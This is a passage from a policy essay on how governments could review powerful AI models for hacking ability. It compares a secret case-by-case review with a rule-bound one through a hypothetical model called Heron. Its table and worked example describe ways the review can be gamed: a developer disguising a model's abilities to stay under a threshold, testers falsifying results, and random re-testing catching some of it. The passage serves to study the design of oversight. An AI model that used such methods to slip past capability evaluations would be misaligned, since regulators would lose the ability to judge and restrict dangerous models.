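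Judges are less reliable when they hear only one side. The court that approves American intelligence surveillance normally hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in applications the court had approved for monitoring Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. An AI law could avoid one-sided hearings by giving the developer a lawyer with a security clearance, or by letting an independent expert argue against the government.

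A congressional committee can look for patterns across many decisions, which a court hearing one company's case can't easily do. It could compare how long each developer waited for a decision and whom officials accepted as trusted partners. But its members receive donations from technology companies, and the president's party may control it, so it should not be the only reviewer.

### One model passing through two reviews

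Suppose a model called Heron completes 70 of 200 secret hacking tasks, and each day of delay costs its developer $20m. In the first review, officials publish no criteria and decide case by case. In the second, if Heron completes more than 60 tasks, officials must limit it to approved defenders until its developer improves the safeguards and Heron passes another test.

| Stage | Unpublished case-by-case review | Rule-bound review |
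|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether Heron needs review | **Can be bought or bent:** an official can exempt it or include it | **Can be bent:** the developer can disguise its abilities to stay below a published threshold |
| Choosing testers | **Can be bought or bent:** a manager picks a lenient or hostile team | **Can be bought:** someone manipulates the random draw |
| Testing | **Can be bought or bent:** testers can drop tasks or repeat them until they get the desired result | **Can be bought:** testers can falsify results or leak tasks, but a second team repeats 20 of them |
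| Timing | **Can be bought or bent:** officials take five days or 30 | **Can be bent:** officials have 20 days, but may stop the clock for a missing document |
| Decision | **Can be bought or bent:** there is no pass mark | Little room, because the score decides |
| Early access | **Can be bought or bent:** officials choose partners privately | **Can be bent:** officials interpret published rules on who counts as a defender |
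| Challenge | **Can be bent:** the developer can only negotiate with the officials who decided | **Can be bent:** a judge rules within ten days, but may defer too much to secret evidence |

In the first review, an official who disliked the developer could take 30 days instead of five and cost it $500m. A friendly official could call Heron's score acceptable and clear the model at once. Neither official would have broken a rule, so an inspector general might find nothing wrong in the file.

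In the second, a bribed tester would have to hide at least ten of Heron's 70 successes. If another team repeats 20 of the 200 tasks at random, it has about a 66% chance of picking at least one of those ten. Heron might fail that task on the second attempt. If it succeeds, the different result would not prove fraud, but it would give an investigator a log to examine. The protection is much weaker near the pass mark. If Heron had completed 62 tasks, the tester would need to hide only two, and the second team would have a 19% chance of picking at least one of them.

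Under the rule-bound review, honest officials could also approve a more dangerous model. Suppose Heron's successor completes only 55 tasks but can attack a kind of power station that did not exist when officials wrote the test. In the first review, an official could stop it on a tester's warning. In the rule-bound review, officials would need an emergency power to restrict it for a few days while they went to court, and they could misuse that power too.

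A developer that wanted to corrupt the first review would have to pay again for each new model. In the second, it would get more for its money by influencing the people who write the next set of tasks, because those tasks would apply to every model until someone replaced them.
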